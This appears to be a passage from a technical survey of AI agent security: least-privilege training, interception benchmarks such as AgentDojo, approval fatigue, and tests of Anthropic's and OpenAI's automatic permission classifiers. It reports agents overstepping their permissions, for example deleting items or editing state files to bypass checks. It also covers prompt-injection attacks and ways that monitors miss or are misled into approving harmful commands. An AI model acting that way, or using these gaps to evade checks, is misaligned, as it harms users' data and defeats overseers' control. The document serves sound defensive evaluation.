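Reading mail to find a reply requires no authority to change data, so if the agent deletes a message, the whole rating for the deletion counts as excess. Using less authority than the task allows earns no bonus. Otherwise, an agent could score well by doing nothing.

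Tu and Tu trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. Excess-authority errors fell from 132 of 2,896 runs (4.56%) to 23 (0.79%). The share of runs that completed the task without such an error rose from 64.4% to 98.5%.

Judging by the totals, the error figures include only runs in which the agent completed its task. The untrained model completed far fewer tasks. As a share of completed runs, errors fell from about 6.6% to 0.8%. Most of the rise to 98.5% came from completing more tasks rather than from greater restraint. The result is also the best of three training attempts. On a smaller set drawn from the same 500 test tasks, the attempt that Tu and Tu chose reached 97.6%, and the other two reached about 86%.

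The training carried over poorly to different tests. On Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios, the trained model made over-privileged choices as often as before, unless the prompt asked for restraint. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that test:

| Model | Over-privileged, standard prompt | Over-privileged, prompt asking for least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
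| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

Training and instructions worked best together, but even then the agent used more access than it needed in over a quarter of the scenarios. Tu and Tu conclude that training should supplement permission checks and sandboxes. Training may make an agent request dangerous access less often, but a read-only token prevents deletion however the agent behaves.

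### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions sometimes block legitimate work. Setting them for each task means predicting what the task will need, and models cannot yet do this reliably. Tu and Tu describe AuthBench, a benchmark in which leading models had to set an agent's permissions in advance. The models withheld access that tasks required and also granted sensitive access that the tasks did not need.

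Restricting permissions also takes work. A user of the GitHub server can create a token that only reads one repository. But Parkinson and colleagues point out that the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write, and the one after that may involve another repository. Each change means a new token or another consent page. The MCP specification warns that badly chosen scopes can interrupt users often, and advises servers to request everything an operation needs at once. Users who tire of these requests may grant broad access instead.

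Some requests do not make clear what the user has authorised. A request to clear old invoices out of the inbox, for example, could mean moving them to a folder or deleting them permanently. According to Tu and Tu, the FORTIS benchmark tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on choosing skills and staying within each skill's limits. The models exceeded those limits more often when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience.

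People can also disagree about such cases. When Wu and colleagues labelled their 200 test skills, two people judged each one independently, and a third reviewed any case they could not agree on. If the evidence was still insufficient, the researchers did not count the action as over-privileged. An assistant handling an unclear request with access to a full inbox has no such reviewers, so it must ask the user or guess.

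## How a test of interception is built

An assistant with permission to send mail can send an invoice to the wrong person, even if its other permissions are narrow. Interception addresses this risk by checking each action at run time, and it can block the action before it takes effect. A test of interception has to measure how much harm the check prevents and how much ordinary work it blocks.

### The parts of a test

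To test a check on the invoice assistant, a researcher could connect the agent to a simulated mailbox filled with made-up messages. The legitimate task is to send the March invoice to a customer. For the attack, the researcher adds a message telling the agent to forward financial records to somebody else. The researcher then runs the agent on the task with and without the attack, and with and without the check.

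Runs with neither an attack nor a defence show how often the agent can do the job. Runs with only the attack show how often it succeeds, so that the defence isn't credited with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. Runs with only the defence show how much legitimate work it prevents. Runs with both show whether the records stay private and whether the customer still gets the invoice.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a still widely used benchmark built on this plan. It simulates four environments: an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 test cases. The attacker's text appears in something the agent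 reads during the task, such as an email or a web page.

The tools in AgentDojo change stored data, such as messages, bookings and bank balances. After each run, one short program uses the data and the agent's answer to check whether the agent completed the user's task. Another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal.

### Checking effects or asking another model

A researcher can ask a second language model to read the trajectory (the record of the run) and judge it, which is easier to extend to new tasks than writing a program for each one. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected this method because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. A check on the actual effect, such as a changed file or a request that reached the attacker's server, does not have this weakness.

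The researcher must still decide which effects count as harm. For example, the agent might try to forward the records but get the attacker's address wrong. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses two definitions. The strict one requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, while the relaxed one also counts failed attempts. The strict definition measures damage, but the relaxed one is a better guide to what the agent might do next time, because an agent that mistypes an address has failed only by chance.

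A poor definition of a successful attack can account for most of the success rate a test reports. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that the benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose from the full list, attack success fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

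Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found mistakes in how AgentDojo measures legitimate work. One Slack task counted as complete only if the recipient had exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed. Some planted attacks overwrote information that the task needed, such as the amounts on a bill. After they corrected these problems, an undefended GPT-4o completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

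### The same runs under three checks

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much conclusions depend on the check used. The study first appeared in April 2026. Gurram later revised it, withdrawing several claims after replacing the original checks. The study involves no attackers, but it matters for any test that reports how many tasks an agent completed.

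The agents, all older models, used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The original checks compared each answer with a stored text, which often only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". One check looked for matching words, and another took a vote among three language models. Gurram replaced them with a program that checks which tools the agent called, with which arguments, what data changed and whether the tool outputs support the answer.

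| Check | Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same 306 runs | Change in error rate after one wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 63.4% | −3.2 points |
| Vote of three language models | 29.4% | +2.5 points |
| Program that examines the run | 5.6% | +22.0 points |

Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 94% of these runs and often made up a result. The word matcher accepted many of these made-up results because they mentioned the right city or event.

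The last column comes from an experiment with 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models. In one run of each pair, Gurram replaced an argument in the agent's first call with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. An answer about the wrong city can still match the stored words, so the word matcher missed the error. The language models marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong with or without the change. Because they marked so many wrong even without it, their ability to detect its effect was limited.

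The choice of check also changed how well a safeguard appeared to work. Gurram had tested a monitor that stopped the agent from answering when it detected signs of an error. According to the word matcher, the monitor cut GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. But under the new program, the monitor caught fewer wrong answers than random stopping would have. It had stopped 186 of the tasks that the program could check, and the agent had got 100 of these wrong without the monitor. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

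There is good reason to trust the program over the other checks. It disagreed with the majority of three human labellers on 18 runs, and the tool outputs supported the program in 16 and the labellers in none. But Gurram developed it while looking at some of the same data, and only one person settled the disagreements. The exact figures also depend on the test software, which let an agent give a final answer before its tool call ran.

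Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to make almost no argument errors because it rarely made a call that could contain one. Attack tests can mislead in the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a weak model may seem hard to attack only because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

### The measures and their formulas

A check on tool calls can block a harmful call (a true positive, TP) or let it through (a false negative, FN). It can also block a harmless call (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). The table shows how the usual measures combine the counts of these four outcomes, and what a check would score if it blocked every call.

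| Measure | Formula | Score if the defence blocks every call |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | successful attacks / attempted attacks | 0% |
| Task success rate | completed legitimate tasks / attempted legitimate tasks | near 0% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 100% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | the share of all calls that are harmful |
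| Recall, or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 100% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | depends on the share of harmful calls |

The first two measures usually count whole runs, and the others can count either runs or single calls. Attack success rate also differs from false-negative rate because attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. The agent may ignore the planted text, or a harmful call that the defence lets through may still fail.

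A defence that blocks every call has an attack success rate of zero and a false-negative rate of zero. It can even have a good F1, which is meant to balance precision and recall. If half the calls in a test are harmful, its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.67. If nine-tenths are harmful, its F1 is 0.95.

Some defences block attacks but also prevent the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a prompt-injection detector on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, to which they had added attacks. The detector cut attack success from 56.1% to 0%, but the agent's task success without any attack fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed harmless tasks also fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a different guard in the same test, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent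 completed 22 harmless tasks, so the first guard's loss of harmless tasks was avoidable.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested guards for agents that change a database. Other people may alter the data after the agent reads it, and the guard must decide whether the agent's planned change is still safe. One guard rejected the agent's change if anything had been altered. It let no unsafe changes through, but it also blocked the agent's change in all 1,600 cases where the alteration was harmless.

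### What happens when attacks are rare

Attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in a test, so most alarms can be false, as with the marketplace scanners. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an organisation's agents make 100,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful. A check detects 90% of the harmful calls and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

- real alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
- false alarms: 1% of 99,900 = 999
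- precision: 90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

If one call in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of harmful calls but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 8% of its alarms are real. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless calls, the same check would raise 90 real alarms and one false one, for a precision of 98.9%. Its F1 would be 0.94 in the test and 0.15 in use. For half its alarms in use to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 1,100.

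Axelsson (1999) concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor for systems that detect intruders on computer networks, and that a useful system might need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that scored 0.879 for ranking hijacked runs above others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When 2% of runs were hijacked and the detector was set to catch about 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of more difficult ones, so a false-positive rate means little unless the researchers also describe the harmless runs they used.

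False positives also add up within a session. As a second illustration, suppose an agent makes 100 harmless calls, and the check has a 1% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others:

chance of at least one wrongful block = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep this chance to 5%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.05% per call. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a check always blocks one type of attachment, people who use that type will be blocked repeatedly, while others won't be affected. The harm also depends on what happens after a block, since an agent that can ask the user for approval may lose a minute rather than the whole task.

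### How researchers use AgentDojo now

AgentDojo has grown since 2024, and recent studies use a version with 949 attack cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fixed bugs in it and added attacker goals. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that these include running an untrusted program, copying user data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The extended benchmark is also available as *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers.

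AgentDojo's standard attacks may no longer reveal much about a defence if the underlying model is strong. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of 20 banking cases with each of two current models, in which no attack succeeded even without a defence. Adding a strict list of permitted actions therefore could not lower the attack success rate, but it reduced task success without attacks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

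Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has already fooled the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts the attacker's tool calls directly into AgentDojo runs and records whether the defence stops them. The test measures how well the defence works once the model has been fooled, but not how often that happens. Even without a defence, some of the inserted calls achieved nothing, for example because the agent had not yet read the data the attacker wanted.

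AgentDojo also contains no malicious tools, only hostile text in the output of legitimate ones, as *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out. A defence could therefore do well on AgentDojo and still miss a tool trojan like postmark-mcp. Testing against poisoned tool descriptions requires a separate benchmark, such as MCPTox.

Benchmark tasks are also often too predictable. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the user's first message in these tasks usually determines everything the agent should do. In real work, the agent may have to read a file before it can decide on the next step. A defence that fixes the plan in advance might pass the benchmark easily but fail at such work.

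### Live runs and recorded runs

In a live test, the agent keeps working after the defence blocks a call. It might try another tool, ask the user or give up, so only a live test can measure how many tasks the agent completes with the defence in place. But live tests cost more. An agent may also act differently on two attempts at the same task, so a small difference between two defences could be due to chance.

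Researchers can instead replay recorded calls through a check, which takes few resources and gives every check exactly the same calls. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed AgentDojo's published recordings of GPT-4o through a set of rules. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. They would have interrupted those harmless runs, but the replay cannot show how many of the tasks would have failed, because the agent had no chance to respond.

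A replay is also limited to what the original researchers recorded. In AgentDojo the user sends one message and never replies, and Kekatos and colleagues found no approval in any of the 6,899 recordings they examined, so a rule that forbids deletion without approval would flag every deletion. The recordings also had no timestamps, so rules about elapsed time could not be tested. By contrast, 52.5% of 1,980 recordings from τ-bench included the user's permission before the agent changed anything. Those recordings contain no labelled attacks, so researchers cannot use them to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

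Zheng and colleagues combined the two methods. They saved 3,456 actions proposed by three models, gave the same proposals to each guard, and carried out the permitted changes on a real database. This made the comparison fair and showed the actual effects, but the agents could not react to a block in this part of the study.

### Planted attacks and harm in real use

When researchers plant the attacks, they know which runs contain one, so they can count how many a defence missed. In real use, nobody knows how many harmful calls went unnoticed, so an organisation cannot calculate its true false-negative rate. For example, Koi found the hidden copying in postmark-mcp, but that discovery does not show how many similar tools remain undetected.

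Real incidents are better evidence than tests of what attackers do, including things that a test's designers did not think of. Monitoring a defence in real use also shows how often it interrupts people's normal work, which a few dozen invented tasks cannot show.

Competitions provide another kind of evidence, because many people invent the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. This result does not show how likely an ordinary user is to suffer an attack, because the participants were trying to cause failures in scenarios set by the organisers.

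### Fixed and adapted attacks

A fixed attack is the same for every defence, so tests are easy to repeat and their results are easy to compare. An adapted attack is one that somebody has revised after seeing how the defence responds. Defences usually do worse against adapted attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adapted ones.

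In January 2025, CAISI reported a larger difference for an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack written for that model succeeded 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others, so tailoring to particular tasks does not alone explain the 81%.

CAISI also tested repeated attempts at five attacker goals. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each goal. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have achieved all five goals within 25 attempts at each. Success rates must therefore differ widely between goals, and CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately. The goals also differ in the harm they cause, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's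 files.

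## Approval of each call by people and by classifiers

The simplest way to intercept a tool call is to show it to the user and wait for them to approve or reject it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a second model that can make this decision in the user's place, and both have published tests of it.

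### How people answer permission prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also says users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates are hard to compare.

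Surveys give more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after answering many of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others. Awareness of the danger therefore did not seem to help, though the heaviest users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

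Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so tools should not treat it as a lasting preference. A host that used past approvals to decide future requests could permanently allow calls that a user approved only because they were tired.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide sensibly. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine regardless of what the script does.

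Users could instead write rules in advance, but this did worse in one experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some left the review to a model, and some wrote their own rules about consequences such as spending or deleting. Salerno and colleagues report that the users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

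### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran the largest direct comparison of people and a classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

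| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the number blocked from 937, with the classifier alone, to only 943. A second check by people who read commands as little as these testers did would therefore add almost nothing.

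Testers' attention also fell over time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of the decline may come from differences between testers, because those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

People probably do better at work than the testers did in this study. The testers had no code or customer data of their own to lose, and someone about to change a company's live database might read the prompt more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should favour a classifier with rules about dangerous commands. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. Still, the gap is so large that a classifier very likely does better than a tired person at spotting an obviously destructive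 command. The study is much weaker evidence about a careful person, or about a command that is dangerous only because the user did not want it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, there was a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covered real work. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

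### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for teams. In August 2026 it became the default on individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code takes these steps in order:

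1. It looks for a rule the user has written that allows the action, forbids it or requires a question. Such a rule usually settles the matter, apart from the very broad allow-rules that auto mode ignores.
2. It allows actions that only read data, and edits to files inside the project folder, with exceptions for certain protected files and for the first read outside the folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and tasks that the agent delegates to other agents.

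A call to the invoice assistant's mail tool would therefore reach the classifier, unless the user had already allowed that tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file edits skip the classifier because users can review them later in the project's version history. Skipping it also saves time on the most common kind of coding work.

The classifier is a separate language model that receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent could use them to persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe. It also removes tool outputs, which are the usual route for prompt injection. If a web page contains an instruction to upload a password file, the classifier receives the attempted upload without that instruction, and the upload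 doesn't match anything the user requested.

With this protection, the classifier can lack information it needs to judge a call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the invoice "to the customer", and the agent finds an address in old mail. The classifier sees the address in the call but not the message it came from, so it cannot tell whether the address belongs to the customer or to an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and gives a similar example, where the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or invented it.

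Anthropic tested other combinations before choosing this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at detecting overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to judge. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had explicitly requested.

As a second defence, a separate detector scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. To succeed, an injection must get past this detector, mislead the agent, and produce a call that the classifier accepts as part of the user's task.

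The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second examines the same information and reasons about it before deciding. The rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as destroying data, sending private material outside the company and disabling security logs. Approval of a related action is not enough, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

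When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. The user can also overrule many blocks in the conversation, but must name the specific danger. "You can force-push" is too vague to permit overwriting a branch's history without a branch name. The user can also forbid actions with a message such as "don't push". But Claude Code may shorten a long conversation and lose that message, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

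Judging a call before it runs also doesn't account for what the tool's own code will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, but the program it ran also did hidden damage.

### Auto mode's results in March and August

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together. It tested them on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

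| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the share of harmless calls that were blocked from about one in 12 to one in 250, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked calls would still have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. Such a block usually does little harm, because the agent can try another way.

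The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to recognise.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might have treated a request to clean up a proposed change as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

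The August results include the 89% from the tester study and a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

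Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These include the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not the miss rate in real use.

The March, tester and Apollo miss rates (17%, 11% and 7%) each come from a different kind of action, so they do not show steady improvement. Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate with the August results. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but does not say how many of those blocks were correct.

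### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. Actions within those limits run without review. Codex must request approval for anything else, and Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted a person. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

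According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts through read-only actions, though it rarely does. In the invoice example, the reviewer could read the old email that contained the customer's address and notice that a stranger had sent it. But unlike Anthropic's classifier, it would also read any instructions the stranger had planted there.

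Whether a call to an MCP tool needs review can depend on labels that the server's author wrote, so calls to a falsely labelled tool might go unreviewed unless the user has set stricter rules.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result another way. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer examines the action again and may still refuse it.

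Trębacz and colleagues published these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overreaching actions that it refused | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt-injection cases that it refused | 99.3% |
| Harmful runs in the hard version of MonitoringBench in which it would have refused at least one action | 96.1% |

The approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved, so the remaining 0.9% is only a rough false-positive rate. A tired user may have approved something that the reviewer was right to refuse. The 99.3% covers running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading files. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed some of these extra cases mostly because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that OpenAI's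 researchers often agreed with its decisions.

The miss rate was about 10% in OpenAI's test of overreach and 17% in Anthropic's. This does not show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI's test used synthetic cases and Anthropic's used 52 real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. OpenAI's internal setup combines Auto-review with limits on which websites Codex can reach and with logs that its security team can examine (OpenAI, 2026).

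### Both products under the same attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5 under prompt injection. These were the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

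| Agent | Attack success without the check | Attack success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0% covers Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the result is good evidence that the models resisted these particular attacks but very weak evidence about the classifier. The fall for Codex was much larger, from 137 successes to 42, but some of it may be due to the sandbox, because the mode without Auto-review also removes the sandbox.

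Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that was not among those tested, so their design did not obviously favour Anthropic. But the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, because Trajectory Labs built its own connection to the browser. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Anthropic did not report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed.

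Researchers have since reported successful attacks on auto mode, including one that Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, discusses.

### Why one test found 81% missed

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from a test without attackers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests in April 2026. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The researchers varied how clearly each request identified its targets, how many items it covered and how serious a mistake would be. For every request, an answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

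The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted list. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%). Another model judged which actions were permitted, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

In 93 of the 253 actions, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a classifier check. Some of these files recorded the state of the simulated system, so deleting a line had the same effect as deleting the item. The agent often edited these files when it could not find the usual command, and it made 51 of the 115 missed changes this way. The classifier examined the other 160 actions. It missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

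Auto mode was stricter in a high-impact environment than in a low-impact one, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured how often the classifier missed real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had later identified as overreach. Ji and colleagues measured the whole permission system, including edits that skip the classifier, on requests designed to be ambiguous, with permitted and forbidden items side by side. A classifier can recognise that uploading a password is dangerous without any information about the user's plans, but it needs information about which file the user meant to decide whether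 to allow the deletion of one old file among several similar ones.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much this missing information matters. The team ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Product | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
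|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex 0.164.0 | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The percentages are a poor basis for ranking the products, because each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed. They also vary between rounds. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

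Yang and colleagues looked for the rule that each forbidden action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In the vaguest version of the job-cancelling task, for example, the request referred to "the stale jobs" without the word "my", but the answer key allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs. The checker had no way to find out whose jobs the user meant. Asking the user has an advantage here because they would know, provided that they read the question.

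The researchers next added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions allowed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

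The "before" figures differ from those in the first table because the checkers judged the original requests again. Misses and false alarms both fell, which is unusual. A stricter threshold normally reduces misses but increases false alarms, as in Anthropic's two stages.

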